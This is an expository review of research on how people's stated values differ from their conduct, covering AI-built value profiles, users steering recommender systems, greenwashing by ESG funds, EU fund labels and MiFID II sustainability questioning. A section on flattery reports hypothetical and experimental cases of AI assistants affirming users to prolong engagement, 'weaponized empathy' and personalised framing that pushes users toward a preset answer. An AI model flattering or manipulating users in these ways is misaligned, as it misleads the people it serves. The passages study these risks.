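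The discussions show that how a person acts, how she sees herself and how she wants to be seen can differ. One employee drafted her messages carefully, and the AI rated her communication as well structured. She agreed that she acted this way and wanted to be seen this way, but said it was "not really who I am." Another employee wanted to appear less worried at work, but their messages contained plenty of worry. The same employee had claimed not to make people laugh very often, but the AI found several examples to the contrary.

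The AI had only seen these people in front of colleagues, so it had learned what they displayed at work. That may be what an employer's assistant needs for communication style, but it would be more of a problem for values. If Maya's company has a climate pledge and she writes enthusiastically about it in meetings, a profile based on those meetings would probably make her look committed to the climate. She might recognise herself in the examples and approve the profile, because she did write those things.

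Reviewing a profile is therefore a useful check on what a person did, but a weaker one on why she did it. The AI had particular trouble with motives to do with image. Its ratings of how much each employee manipulated impressions had almost no correlation with the employees' own ratings (−0.03). This estimate is very rough because it comes from only 20 people, and people may not admit to manipulation. Still, together with the poor result for face in the study by Yun and colleagues, it suggests that these systems are worst at noticing the motive that would make someone's statements misleading.

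### Users who steer what the software learns

People may also behave differently when they know software is learning from them, as applicants do when they expect an AI to assess them. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues tested for this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) using a music player they built. They analysed the behaviour of 657 people, who each used the player for two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, they told one group that the software would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song. They gave a third group no explanation. The player actually chose songs at random for everyone.

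People who thought that likes and dislikes mattered used them for 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among those who thought that listening time mattered. The first group may have taken its instructions as a hint to use likes and dislikes. A hint can't explain why the second group used them less than people who had received no explanation, because its instructions never mentioned them.

The researchers also told half the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. These people used 3.6 more likes and dislikes than the others and moved through the songs faster, presumably to give the software more to learn from. In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants reported doing similar things on real platforms. Some ignored content they liked because they didn't want too much of it later. Others used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different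 moods.

Cen and colleagues describe two kinds of user. A naive user chooses whatever she will enjoy most now. A strategic user tries to maximise her total enjoyment, including from later recommendations that depend on her choice. Suppose Maya would get 5 units of enjoyment from a video about sports cars. She expects that if she watches it, her next ten recommendations will all be about cars and worth 1 unit each, but if she skips it, they will be worth 2 each. Watching gives her 5 + 10 = 15 units and skipping gives her 20, so she skips. Software that treated her as naive would infer that she found sports cars dull.

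Maya is treating the software as an audience because she wants its picture of her to lead to better recommendations. She doesn't need its good opinion. That picture might be closer to the values she would endorse on reflection than a record of everything she watched when she was tired. Or it might show the person she would like to be, who watches documentaries. We can't tell which from the experiment, because it measured how people's behaviour changed, not whether the change would have helped the software understand them better.

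Steering is harder for people whose habits work against their intentions. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, modelled users who decide rationally whether to open something, but who then stay for as long as impulse keeps them there. The algorithm tries to maximise the time they spend. For example, suppose that angry arguments about the climate hold Maya for 20 minutes on average, while calm explanations, which she values more, hold her for 5. If she opens everything, the algorithm will show her arguments. If she opens an argument with probability *p* and always opens an explanation, explanations bring in more time only when

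20*p* < 5, so *p* < 1/4.

Maya therefore has to refuse more than three-quarters of the arguments. If she enjoys them a little, she gives up that enjoyment now for a benefit that comes only later. Shirali shows that users can align the algorithm with their interests if they look further ahead than a critical horizon, which can be long. If they are more short-sighted, the algorithm's objective prevails. Other users who do want the arguments make the task harder, because Maya has to distinguish herself from them.

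A small signal that takes effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, can shorten the horizon considerably. It lets Maya open an argument and still tell the algorithm she would rather see something else. The result is purely theoretical, but it suggests that a click that brings no pleasure may be better evidence of what someone values than an hour of viewing. People have little reason to make the extra effort unless they want the recommendations to change. A remark to a chatbot takes less effort, and the user may enjoy making it.

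### Flattering the user's self-image

An assistant flatters a user's self-image when it confirms what she would like to be true of herself, whatever the evidence. A company that profits from long conversations has a reason to allow this. Shirali describes a hypothetical therapy chatbot that keeps people talking by affirming them, even though this delays their progress. An assistant could similarly tell Maya that her thoughtful questions show how much she cares about the planet. She would probably enjoy hearing it and keep talking.

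There is some direct evidence that advice can become more persuasive when an AI fits it to a person's values. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, September 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people ranked three anonymous drug company shares, discussed them with an AI and ranked them again. The researchers chose shares that were about equally good investments and decided in advance which ranking the AI would argue for, regardless of what the participant thought. For half the participants, the AI framed its arguments to suit their demographic details and values.

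This framing raised the share of people who reconsidered their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%, and roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the AI's ranking. Participants noticed that the advice was personal and felt more influenced by it, but their ratings of the AI's correctness, trustworthiness and likeability were not detectably higher than other participants' ratings. Adapting the AI's manner to participants' personalities instead did not reliably change their rankings.

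In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, the framing made the reasons sound more personal but left the recommendation and the evidence unchanged. This is relevant to assistants that remember what users care about, although the experiment did not study flattery and its participants did not have a long history with the AI. An assistant that has stored "cares about the environment" could present almost any fund as the natural choice for someone like Maya. This would work whether the value was sincere or displayed, and perhaps better if she was anxious to live up to it.

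An assistant's explanations can also change how people see themselves. The man who had rated national security at 5 started to doubt his answer after reading a fluent argument for a 2. Yun and colleagues warn of what they call weaponized empathy, where a chatbot sounds understanding in order to steer people or extract information. They also worry that a profile could preserve a passing mood, such as stress before an exam, and that people might come to believe it describes who they are. By the end of their study, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values, although the model's predictions were only moderately accurate.

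Flattery is hard to identify from a single conversation, because a pleasant description may be true. The employee who turned out to be funnier than expected received a compliment, but examples supported it. Researchers could instead give an assistant two invented users with identical spending records, one of whom often describes herself as green, and have both ask whether they live sustainably. If the assistant gave her the more favourable answer, it would be rewarding her description, since her spending is no different.

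## Sustainable funds: labels, holdings and votes

When an investment firm puts the word "sustainable" in a fund's name, it displays a value, much as Maya does on her professional profile. But US funds must also disclose which companies they own shares in and how they vote those shares at company meetings. Researchers can therefore check a fund's claims against a long public record, which they can rarely do with a person.

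Investment firms usually make these claims in terms of ESG, which stands for environmental, social and governance. Governance covers how a company is run, for example whether its board is independent of its chief executive. An ESG score rates a company on these criteria. Fund managers buy these scores from specialist firms because investigating hundreds of companies themselves would be slow and expensive.

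Some ESG scores describe how a company treats people and the environment. Others, such as the risk ratings from the research firm Sustainalytics, estimate how much ESG problems threaten the company's own value. A company could do well on the second kind while causing a lot of harm, if the harm was unlikely to cost it money.

Greenwashing means claiming more environmental or social merit than one's conduct supports. To detect it, some researchers look at what a fund owns, some at how it votes, and some at whether it does what its prospectus (the document that describes a fund to investors) promises. Their conclusions differ partly because they judge conduct by different standards.

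### What ESG funds own

Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2022), in *Do ESG funds make stakeholder-friendly investments?*, compared 147 US funds that described themselves as ESG funds between 2010 and 2018 with 2,428 other funds run by the same investment firms in the same years. Using the same firms kept any firm that was careful about all its funds from distorting the result. They also controlled for how much of each fund was invested in technology, in oil, gas and coal, and in "sin" industries such as tobacco. For each fund, they calculated measures including the share of its money in companies that US federal agencies had penalised that year.

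| Measure | ESG funds compared with the same firms' other funds | Average for all funds |
|---|---|---|
| Money in companies with a labour violation | 3.8 percentage points more | 37% |
| Money in companies with an environmental violation | No clear difference, but higher fines | 15% |
| Money in companies with a consumer protection violation | 2.3 points less | 13% |
| Money in companies that disclose their direct emissions | 9.3 points more | 63% |
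| Direct emissions per dollar of revenue | No clear difference | – |
| Emissions by suppliers and other indirect sources, per dollar of revenue | Higher | – |
| ESG scores from two large providers | Higher | – |

The ESG funds did worse than the same firm's ordinary funds on labour, better on consumer protection and about the same on direct emissions. Large companies have more workplaces where something can go wrong and tend to publish more, so company size may explain some of the difference in labour violations. Even so, an investor who paid for an ESG fund would expect it to do clearly better, and on most measures it didn't. The ESG funds also charged higher fees and appeared to earn lower returns.

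The two providers gave the ESG funds' companies higher scores even though those companies' conduct was no better overall. To find out why, Raghunandan and Rajgopal tracked companies from year to year. A company's scores tended to be higher when it published more ESG information, and in particular when it disclosed its direct emissions. But the scores did not fall when federal agencies penalised the company, and they had little relation to how much it emitted.

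Suppose one haulage company has old lorries and publishes a long report that includes its emissions, while a competitor has cleaner lorries and publishes nothing. If sustainability scores depend on disclosure, the first company will probably score higher, and a fund manager who relies on scores will unintentionally buy shares in the dirtier company. Companies with more to hide may also have the strongest reason to publish long reports.

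Disclosure has some value, because once a company has published its emissions, outsiders can see whether they fall. But a score that gives credit for disclosure should also take account of the figures disclosed.

Checks by outsiders may help. Funds that the research firm Morningstar designated as low-carbon owned companies with slightly lower direct emissions relative to revenue than ordinary funds from the same fund managers did, while other ESG funds did not. But this evidence is nearly circular, because Morningstar awarded the designation for low carbon risk, based partly on data from the same years.

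Another explanation is that the funds never promised to pick well-behaved companies and used ESG information only to avoid financial risks. Raghunandan and Rajgopal checked this by reading the prospectuses of the 25 largest ESG funds. In 22 of them, the funds gave ESG issues as reasons to buy or avoid a company without mentioning financial consequences. For those funds at least, it seems fair to compare what they promised with the conduct of the companies they hold.

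### How funds vote when the result is close

Shareholders can propose that a company change its conduct, for example by recycling more or reporting the pay gap between men and women. All shareholders, including funds, then vote on the proposal. *Mutual Funds’ Strategic Voting on Environmental and Social Issues* (Michaely, Ordonez-Calafi and Rubio, 2024) examined votes on 1,866 environmental and social proposals at 420 US companies between 2011 and 2021. Only 78 passed.

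They counted a fund as sustainable if its name contained a word such as "green", "climate" or "social". They also classed investment firms as supportive or unsupportive, based on how each firm's funds had voted on such proposals in the past. Sustainable funds at supportive firms voted for 71.5% of the proposals, compared with 7.5% for ordinary funds at unsupportive firms.

Sustainable funds at unsupportive firms are the interesting case, because their investors and their parent firm want different things. Michaely and colleagues modelled this conflict. The parent firm loses *c* if a proposal passes, and the fund's vote decides the result with probability *β*. If the fund votes against the proposal, its investors find out with probability *μ*, and the fund then loses *k*, perhaps because they withdraw their money. If the investors want the proposal to pass, the fund votes for it only when

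*βc* ≤ *μk*.

For example, suppose a climate proposal would cost the parent firm $1 million if it passed. There is a 10% chance that investors would notice a vote against it, and their reaction would cost the firm $50,000, so voting against it costs $5,000 on average. If the fund has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding the result, voting for the proposal costs $1,000 on average, and the fund supports it. If the chance is 1 in 100, voting for it costs $10,000 on average, and the fund opposes it. The model therefore predicts that these funds will support proposals that are sure to pass or fail and withdraw their support when the result is close.

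Michaely and colleagues tested this on proposals that received between 20% and 80% of the vote, and counted a result between 45% and 55% as close. When the result was not close, sustainable funds at unsupportive firms were 21.7 percentage points more likely than ordinary funds at such firms to vote for a proposal. When it was close, the difference shrank by 13.2 points, to about 8.5.

A fund's average support would not reveal this. Suppose two funds each vote on ten climate proposals, only two of which have close results. The first fund supports the eight proposals whose results are not close and opposes the other two. The second supports both close ones and six of the others. Both can report 80% support, but the first fund opposed the only two proposals where its vote might have made a difference. Close votes distinguish a fund that wants results from one that only wants to look green. Both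 would support a proposal that is bound to fail equally readily, because doing so has almost no consequences for the parent firm.

The pattern could have other explanations, because managers might not know in advance which results will be close. But Michaely and colleagues could explain 63.5% of the variation in results from information available before the vote, such as how similar proposals had done the year before and what an influential voting adviser recommended. When they used predicted results instead of actual ones, the pattern was weaker but still present.

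The pattern remained when the researchers compared funds at the same firm voting on the same proposal, so differences in quality between close proposals and others are less likely to explain it. Sustainable funds at supportive firms did not pull back from close votes. The pattern was also absent on governance proposals, where it should have appeared if the funds were just trying to please company managers.

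More generally, votes reflect beliefs as well as values. *Information and Preferences in Shareholder Voting* (Barry, Pinnington and Zhao, 2025) argues that shareholders' preferences are hard to infer from their votes because shareholders also consider what others' votes imply about a proposal. A fund's vote can decide the result only if the other shareholders are evenly split, and such a split suggests that the case for the proposal is doubtful. A fund that sincerely cared about the climate could therefore hesitate to support a climate proposal. But it is not obvious why this would affect sustainable funds at unsupportive firms so much more than those at supportive ones.

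This whole pattern of displayed support came from funds sold to institutions, such as pension schemes, which have the staff to look up voting records. These funds attracted less new money if their average support for environmental and social proposals was low. Funds sold to individual savers, who were unlikely to check, faced no such penalty. At unsupportive firms, the sustainable funds sold to savers voted just like the ordinary ones, whether or not the result was close.

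### Evidence that most funds keep their promises

Other researchers have reached more favourable conclusions. Dumitrescu, Gil-Bazo and Zhou (2023), in *Defining Greenwashing*, argue that it is unfair to judge a fund by its holdings alone, because some funds buy shares in badly behaved companies to improve them. One of their examples is a Calvert fund that had a below-average sustainability rating from Morningstar in early 2020 but supported 80.2% of shareholders' ESG proposals that year. The median fund in their data supported 44%.

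Dumitrescu and colleagues therefore count a fund as a greenwasher only if it fails on both holdings and votes. It must claim an ESG orientation in its name or stated objective, have a Morningstar rating of average or lower, and support fewer than 70% of shareholders' ESG proposals in a year. Of the 130 US funds that made such a claim between 2016 and 2020, 31 (24%) met this definition, and those 31 held 30% of the money. The researchers conclude that claims that greenwashing is everywhere are exaggerated.

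The 24% depends heavily on the researchers' cutoffs. They set the voting cutoff at 70% support because that was the median among ESG funds, so about half of the funds were bound to fall below it. About 40% of the funds had a rating of average or lower. If ratings and votes were unrelated, about half of that 40%, or 20% of all the funds, would fail on both, which is not much lower than the actual figure. The figure would also change if ESG funds in general became more or less active voters and the researchers moved the voting cutoff to match.

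The definition is also lenient in some ways. A fund with a high rating qualifies however it votes, although work by Raghunandan and Rajgopal suggests that high scores may just reflect disclosure. A fund can also qualify on its average support if it votes for proposals that have no chance of passing and against those where the vote is close.

The labels are still informative. More than 60% of the ESG funds had an above-average or high rating, compared with 40% of other funds. The ESG funds also voted for ESG proposals more often. If an assistant knew only that a fund was labelled sustainable, it would be right to expect somewhat greener holdings and votes.

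Yang and Yasuda (2026), in *Decoding Sustainable Investment Strategies*, trained a language model to classify US funds by the reason their prospectuses gave for considering sustainability. In 2023 there were 1,523 sustainable funds with $1.7 trillion in assets. Funds with a financial aim, which use ESG information to improve returns or reduce risk, held 88% of the money. Funds with a moral aim, which avoid industries that their investors object to, held 10%. Only 2%, about $29 billion, was in funds that aimed to change what companies do.

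The funds' behaviour largely fitted these aims. Financial funds owned companies with high ESG scores and low emissions relative to their revenue. Moral funds avoided industries such as tobacco. The third group, which Yang and Yasuda call impact funds, put more money than the others into high-emission industries, such as electricity generation, and was the most likely to vote for proposals to change a company's conduct.

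After impact funds bought shares in a company, its emissions per dollar of revenue fell compared with those of similar companies. Yang and Yasuda found no such fall after financial or moral funds bought in. The impact funds may have caused the improvement, or they may have been good at choosing companies that were about to improve anyway.

These results make some apparent hypocrisy look more like misunderstanding. A fund that said only that it would manage risks has not broken a promise by owning a company with a poor labour record. The results seem to conflict with what Raghunandan and Rajgopal found in the 25 largest funds' prospectuses, but the two studies cover different years and funds. Raghunandan and Rajgopal used a list of funds that made sustainability central to their strategy, while Yang and Yasuda included many more funds, some of which had only recently added sustainability language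 to their prospectuses.

If Maya wants her pension to reduce emissions, she could choose a fund that follows its prospectus fully and still doesn't reduce them. She couldn't learn this from the word "sustainable" alone. An assistant could read the prospectus and tell her which of the three aims the fund has. It would also need to ask her which one she wants, since she might only want to avoid owning oil companies.

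### Labels in the European Union

The European Union (EU) has tried to make funds' claims easier to judge. Since March 2021, its Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation has required funds to place themselves in one of three groups, which the industry calls by their article numbers. Article 9 funds have a sustainable objective, Article 8 funds promote environmental or social characteristics, and Article 6 funds do neither.

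*The Effects of Regulating Greenwashing* (Allcott, Egan and colleagues, 2026) compares the flow of money into each group, and the sustainability of the funds' holdings, before and after the rules began. It finds little effect on either. Smeets, one of the researchers, reports in *The Limited Effects of Regulating Greenwashing* that about 7% of funds started in Article 9, 57% in Article 8 and 35% in Article 6. Investors hardly reacted when many funds moved down from Article 9 to Article 8 in late 2022, after regulators began to look more closely.

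Article 9 funds had lower emissions and better sustainability ratings than Article 8 funds, which in turn did better than Article 6 funds. Investors preferred funds marketed as sustainable, which attracted more money than other funds both before and after the change. But investors could already tell most of this from funds' names and stated aims, so the label "Article 9" added very little to a name like "Global Climate Solutions".

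The labels were also confusing. In an experiment, Allcott and colleagues showed investors the labels either alone or with a plain explanation. The labels alone barely changed which funds people chose, but adding the explanation shifted choices significantly towards more sustainable funds. Some participants may have responded because they now understood the funds, and others because the explanation made it clearer which choice the researchers would approve of. Real purchases after a rule change would be better evidence.

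On 19 November 2026, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reached a political agreement to change the EU's rules, according to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement to simplify transparency rules for sustainable financial products* (2026). There will be three new categories, which Sustainability Online's *EU reaches agreement on new sustainability disclosure rules for financial products* (2026) lists as sustainable, transition and ESG basics. Sustainable products contribute to sustainability objectives. Transition products invest in companies or projects that are not yet sustainable but have a credible plan to become so. ESG basics products take account of ESG criteria but don't qualify for either of the other categories. In every category, at least 70% of a product's investments must fit its strategy, and the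 product must exclude harmful industries, according to Anadolu Agency's *AB, finansal ürünlerde sürdürülebilirlik kurallarını sadeleştirecek* (2026).

The new names are easier to understand, in line with the experiment's findings, but they will help only if the criteria behind them are sound. In September the industry association Eurosif (2026) objected to a European Parliament committee's draft that would let a company expanding its fossil fuel business count as "transition" if at least 20% of its capital spending met the EU's definition of green activity and it satisfied further conditions, such as having a plan to cut its emissions. Negotiators may have changed this since. Savers would also not see the new categories before mid-2028, whether the rules apply 18 or 24 months after entering into force. The law firm Proskauer (2026) reported before the agreement that the Council wanted 24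 months.

An earlier EU reform shows how firms might respond. In May 2025, guidelines from the EU's markets regulator limited fossil fuel investments in funds with words such as "sustainable" or "impact" in their names. *Greenwashing in ESG Funds* (2026), a report by Urgewald and other campaign groups, found that funds with such names now hold less in fossil fuels. But many firms had renamed their funds instead of selling the investments, and so kept €11.4 billion, more than 60% of the fossil fuel investments that the guidelines originally affected. Some chose words such as "screened" or "advanced", which the guidelines don't cover.

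When a fund drops "sustainable" from its name but keeps its oil shares, its name matches its investments more closely, which is what a rule about names can be expected to achieve. Savers are then less likely to be misled by the name, though "screened" may still sound green to many of them. The same groups warn that if "ESG basics" follows the Commission's original proposal, over €100 billion could remain in companies that are expanding their fossil fuel businesses or lack an adequate plan to give up coal. These groups want stricter rules, but their concern is reasonable because most savers will probably expect "ESG" to mean higher standards than that.

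### Green commitments that firms keep quiet about

A firm may also have a green commitment and say little about it, which people in the industry call greenhushing. The firm is concealing its commitment, like the trader who gave to charity but laughed along when colleagues mocked do-gooders. Large US investment firms have a reason to keep quiet, because some politicians attack them for doing too much about ESG and others for doing too little.

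The evidence for concealment is weaker than the evidence for greenwashing. Researchers can find greenwashing by looking for conduct that contradicts a firm's claims, but a firm that keeps quiet makes no claims for them to check.

Michaely and colleagues found some funds with environmental or social aims that their names didn't mention. They read the prospectuses of 200 randomly chosen funds with no environmental or social word in their names, and 3 had such aims. Of the 128 funds in their data that Morningstar listed as sustainable in 2018, 12 had names that gave no sign of it. These funds hid little, since anyone could read about their aims in the prospectus. The data end in 2021, so they can't show whether firms have since become quieter about such aims.

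Votes show a larger mismatch. Ordinary funds at supportive firms voted for environmental and social proposals more often than sustainable funds at unsupportive firms did. An investor who wanted her shares to support such proposals would have done better, on average, with a plainly named fund from the right firm. (The researchers point out that this is partly built in, because they classified firms by their past votes.)

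Political pressure may also make a firm's votes a poor guide to its values. Massa (2024), in *Research shows major mutual funds vote for political influence*, describes a study with Lei Zhang of how US funds voted between 2004 and 2021. They concluded that the largest investment firms shifted their votes on environmental and social proposals to suit the political mood in Washington. If so, a firm's vote on climate action may reflect the government's view rather than its own. In Kuran's terms, the firm would be falsifying its preferences for an audience of politicians and regulators.

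It is therefore hard to know why a firm has stopped talking about the climate. It may have given up its commitment, it may never have had one, or it may be carrying on in private. Researchers could tell these apart by checking whether the firm's votes in close contests and the emissions of the companies in its funds changed when its language did.

### Whose values a fund's record reveals

A fund's claims, holdings and votes often come from different people. The marketing department may choose the name, a portfolio manager may pick companies by their ESG scores, and a central team may cast the votes for all the firm's funds. The clients may disagree about what they want. Everyone involved could be sincere. The manager may trust the scores, and the voting team may believe its duty is to earn the highest return. The clients would still be misled, but the gap between the fund's name and its votes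 would not show that anyone had lied to them.

This excuse is less convincing for the pattern in close votes. If a central team cast identical votes for every fund, the sustainable funds would never vote differently from the rest. At unsupportive firms they did, mostly when their votes were unlikely to change the result, so somebody at those firms was probably treating the sustainable funds separately and considering the likely result. However, Michaely and colleagues inferred this from the votes and had no record of the managers' thinking.

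The example of funds shows that choices with consequences are worth looking at, but an assistant should not use the 24% of funds that Dumitrescu and colleagues call greenwashers to estimate how many of its users exaggerate their concern for the environment. Maya both talks about the climate and chooses her pension. She can have conflicting motives, but unlike a fund, she has no parent firm to overrule her.

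## Savers whose advisers must ask about their values

Maya's assistant may never ask her directly what she values, but financial advisers in the European Union must ask clients about their "sustainability preferences" and act on the answers. This requirement took effect on 2 August 2022 under MiFID II, the EU's rules on investment services. Banks record what clients say and what they buy, so researchers can compare the two for people investing their own savings.

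### How the duty works

Brühl, Radetzky and Stolper (2025), in *Shaping the compass?*, describe how a German savings bank carries out the duty. The adviser begins by asking whether the client wants sustainable products. A client who says yes can then ask for any of the following:

- investments in activities that the EU Taxonomy, an official classification, counts as environmentally sustainable
- investments that meet the definition of "sustainable" in the disclosure law behind the Article 8 and Article 9 labels
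- products that take account of the main harm their investments do to people and the environment.

Finally, she can set a minimum share of her portfolio that must meet her criteria. Each answer narrows what the adviser may recommend. If the bank has nothing that fits, the client has to revise her preferences before the adviser can recommend something else, and the adviser must record the change and the reason for it. Suppose Maya wants at least half of her savings in Taxonomy investments, but the bank can offer only 20%. If she accepts that and the adviser records only the 20%, nobody reading the file later will know that she wanted more.

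Like the adviser, an assistant could ask the saver about her values, store her answer and use it to decide which funds to show her. She might also answer to impress the assistant, as she might with the adviser. If clients mainly wanted to impress their advisers, we would expect most of them to say yes, because it sounds public-spirited, but very few do.

### What happened when the question became compulsory

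The savings bank started asking in July 2020, two years before it had to. Brühl and colleagues analysed 18,250 meetings with 12,355 clients held between then and August 2023. Clients stated a preference for sustainable products in 9.6% of meetings while the question was voluntary, and in 5.9% once it was compulsory. Among private banking clients, who have the most to invest, the share fell from 10.3% to 2.6%.

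The duty may not have caused all of this decline. At the same time, the bank replaced one general question with the more technical set, and some clients may have said no to get on with the meeting. The share had also reached 23% in the early months of voluntary asking, so interest was already falling before the law required the questions.

Clients rejected sustainable products in fewer than 0.5% of meetings in both periods, and nearly all the rest expressed no particular preference. The clients who said yes were rarely specific. About 65% of them chose none of the three kinds of investment, and 92% set no minimum share.

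Advisers did respond to the answers. Under the compulsory system, 82% of the funds they recommended to clients with a stated preference were green, up from 57% before. For other clients the figure was 33%, up from 28%. (Green here mostly means an Article 8 or Article 9 fund, which is a fairly low bar.)

But clients often ignored the advice. On average they invested about a third of the amount advisers recommended. Those who had stated a preference were no more likely than others to follow the advice, and once the question became compulsory they followed it somewhat less.

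Brühl and colleagues conclude that stated preferences rarely changed what clients invested in, but the effect appears larger in their own figures. If an adviser recommended €10,000 of funds to each of two clients, by their estimates a client with a stated preference would invest about €2,600 and a client without one about €3,400. If each followed green and other recommendations equally readily, the first would buy roughly €2,100 of green funds and the second €1,100. So clients who stated a preference probably made greener purchases, because advisers offered them greener funds. We can't tell how many of them would have bought those funds without being asked.

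### Why so few ask for what so many own

In *Sustainability preference elicitation under MiFID II*, Kölbel and Weder (2024) surveyed banks in Switzerland and Liechtenstein that have clients covered by the EU rules. Five banks, with more than 40,000 such clients between them, reported how many had stated a preference.

| Bank | Clients holding some sustainable products | Clients with a recorded preference |
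|---|---|---|
| 4 | 82.0% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 38.0% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 35.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| 1 | Not reported | 16.2% |
| Average | 40.2% | 4.9% |

The averages give every bank equal weight. They also cover different sets of banks, because the bank with the most stated preferences did not report holdings. Among the four banks that reported both, an average of only 2.1% of clients had a recorded preference, so the gap is wider than the one between the headline figures of 5% and 40%.

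Kölbel and Weder consider three explanations, and the simplest is that few clients care. They think this unlikely, because 40% of clients hold sustainable products and academic surveys find that 50% to 75% of investors want them. Neither reason is very strong, because some people in those surveys may have been displaying a value, and a client can own a sustainable fund without having wanted one. The German advisers recommended many green funds to clients who never asked for them. At bank 4, where 82% of clients hold sustainable products and 2% asked for them, the holdings probably reflect what the bank sells more than what clients want.

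Brooks and Williams (2025) add to this doubt in *Investing responsibly*, which compared real clients' answers to a sustainability questionnaire with the ESG ratings of the funds those clients bought through advisers. Clients with stronger views held higher-rated funds on average, but the relationship was weaker than the researchers expected, and people with little interest in sustainability often held highly rated funds. Limited interest is therefore more plausible than Kölbel and Weder allow.

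Clients may also understate their preferences for strategic reasons. A client who says yes can usually choose only sustainable products, whereas one who says nothing can choose any product, so someone who cares about the climate might sensibly keep quiet. This would be the reverse of social desirability bias. The steep fall among private banking clients fits this explanation if wealthier clients are better at spotting what they would give up. But the explanation depends on clients understanding the consequences of saying yes, and neither study asked them whether they did.

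The design of the question may also matter. Saying yes often means committing all of one's money, although most investors prefer a mixture. Clients also have to opt in, and people without strong views tend to accept the default. The savings bank's results support this, because few of its clients either asked for sustainable products or rejected them. If banks made clients opt out instead, the share recorded as wanting sustainable products would probably jump, but many of the additional clients would be people who didn't mind either way.

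The University of St. Gallen's *Sustainability Preferences under MiFID II* (2024) acknowledges that the survey documents the gap but not the reasons for it. An experiment could help identify them. A bank could randomly assign clients to an opt-in or an opt-out question, and promise half of each group that they could still see every product after saying yes. If the promise alone led many more clients to opt in, that would be good evidence of strategic silence.

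### Advisers who record something else

These explanations assume that the bank's records show what clients said, but often they may not. For *Do advisors respond to investors' preferences?* (2024), Cauthorn, Eckert and colleagues trained 97 people to pose as clients in Germany. These mystery shoppers told advisers they had inherited €20,000 and wanted to invest it for at least ten years. Each had a scripted sustainability preference that matched one of the categories in EU law, so the researchers knew what the adviser should have written down.

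The shoppers completed 414 consultations between March and August 2023. The researchers could check the adviser's record of the preference in 219 cases, and it was wrong in 78% of them. On average, 87% of the recommended products matched the shopper's attitude to risk, but only 46% matched the sustainability preference. In an earlier summary of the project, *Do Sustainable Private Investors Get What They ask For?*, Eckert and colleagues reported that advisers failed to ask about sustainability at all in 22% of cases.

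Shoppers had instructions to raise the subject themselves if the adviser didn't. When they raised it, the record was 18 percentage points more likely to be wrong. Cauthorn and colleagues suggest that these advisers understood the request but wanted to stay free to recommend anything. Advisers who forget to ask may also be careless with forms.

Carelessness explains only some of the errors. Errors were 25 points more likely at banks that recommended mostly one fund manager's products, where an adviser would have had fewer suitable funds to offer. Recommendations also tended to match the record better when the record was wrong. Some advisers may have changed the preference they recorded to suit the products they had. If so, an inspector who compared only the paperwork with the recommendations would find nothing wrong.

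Other checks have had mixed results. In 2022 the 2 Degrees Investing Initiative's *Assessing client sustainability preferences* reported low compliance across 253 visits in six EU countries, though the duty was very new. France's financial regulator, the AMF, found that bank advisers were still not systematically asking about sustainability preferences between September 2023 and March 2024. After 100 visits to 16 institutions, its German counterpart, BaFin, reported some good results on identifying them.

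An adviser can also distort an answer without meaning to. Brühl and colleagues cite a study of more than 7,000 consultations at a German savings bank, in which clients of male advisers had higher recorded risk tolerance than similar clients of female advisers. The study's researchers think the advisers were projecting their own attitudes onto clients.

This makes the 5% figure harder to interpret. Suppose 10 of 100 clients say they want sustainable products and the adviser records half of them as having no preference. The bank will report 5%, and a researcher may look for reasons why clients are so reluctant to state a preference. The mystery shoppers' results don't show how common this error is, because recording the wrong kind of sustainable product also counted as a mistake.

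### What leads people to buy sustainable funds

Bank records also don't show why people who want sustainable funds buy them. *Why Do Investors Hold Socially Responsible Mutual Funds?* (Riedl and Smeets, 2016; final version published 2017) linked Dutch investors' fund records to their behaviour in an anonymous game. Two investors each started with €50. One could send some of it to the other, the researchers tripled that amount, and the recipient decided how much to send back. A recipient who cared only about money would send nothing back.

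Recipients who shared equally were 14 percentage points more likely to hold a socially responsible share fund than those who kept everything, a large difference given that only 16% of the sample held one. These investors had bought their funds online without an adviser, so nobody would know what they held unless they mentioned it. Responsible funds also charged higher fees, averaging 2.2% a year compared with 1.5% for conventional funds, and only 16.5% of their holders expected higher returns from them. Many of these people do seem to have acted on a sincere value.

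Holding such a fund shows less about how much someone cares. On average, holders had only 23% of their share investments in responsible funds, and the more generous holders did not invest a significantly larger proportion in them.

Riedl and Smeets also found signs of an image motive. They asked investors to rate, on a seven-point scale, how far they agreed that they often talked about investments with others. Each extra point on the scale went with a 2.3-percentage-point higher chance of holding a responsible fund. The measure is crude, since people may talk about investments because they enjoy the subject. The effect also lost statistical significance when the researchers divided investors into those who talked more and those who talked less.

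A more telling result is that investors who were less generous in the game but talked a lot about investing put a smaller share of their money into responsible funds, if they held any. We would expect this of people who wanted to be able to mention a green fund without putting much money into it.

Brodback, Heimann and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Motivations for Socially Responsible Investing*, tested the image motive in an experiment. They asked 3,092 clients of French financial institutions how they would divide a €5,000 prize between one responsible fund and one or more ordinary ones. One participant would win the prize, invested as he or she had chosen. The researchers told some participants that the institution's website would publish the winner's choices.

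Participants who expected publication put an estimated 0.6 percentage points more into the responsible fund, which was not a significant difference (95% interval from about −1 to +2). Brodback and colleagues suggest that people gain more prestige from talking about their investments privately than from a news item.

A simpler explanation is that each participant had only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of winning, so hardly anyone had reason to expect publicity. The experiment is good evidence that a remote chance of publicity doesn't affect investors much, but we can't infer much from it about how Maya would choose if her colleagues were certain to find out.

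The number of funds mattered far more. Participants put 57% of the money into the responsible fund when it had one alternative and 29% when it had four. An assistant that offered Maya only two funds could therefore easily overestimate how much she cares about responsible investing.

### Whether savers overstate what they would pay

People often say they would pay more for something virtuous than they actually pay when money is at stake. Economists call this hypothetical bias. Engler, Gutsche and Ziegler (2025), in *Does the willingness to pay for sustainable investments differ …?*, looked for it among 2,153 investors in Germany and France. Participants made six choices, each between four real bond funds that differed in sustainability, past returns, fees and the share of EU bonds. About half knew that the researchers would pick ten people at random, invest €500 for each according to one of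 their choices and pay out the result a year later. For the others, the choices were hypothetical.

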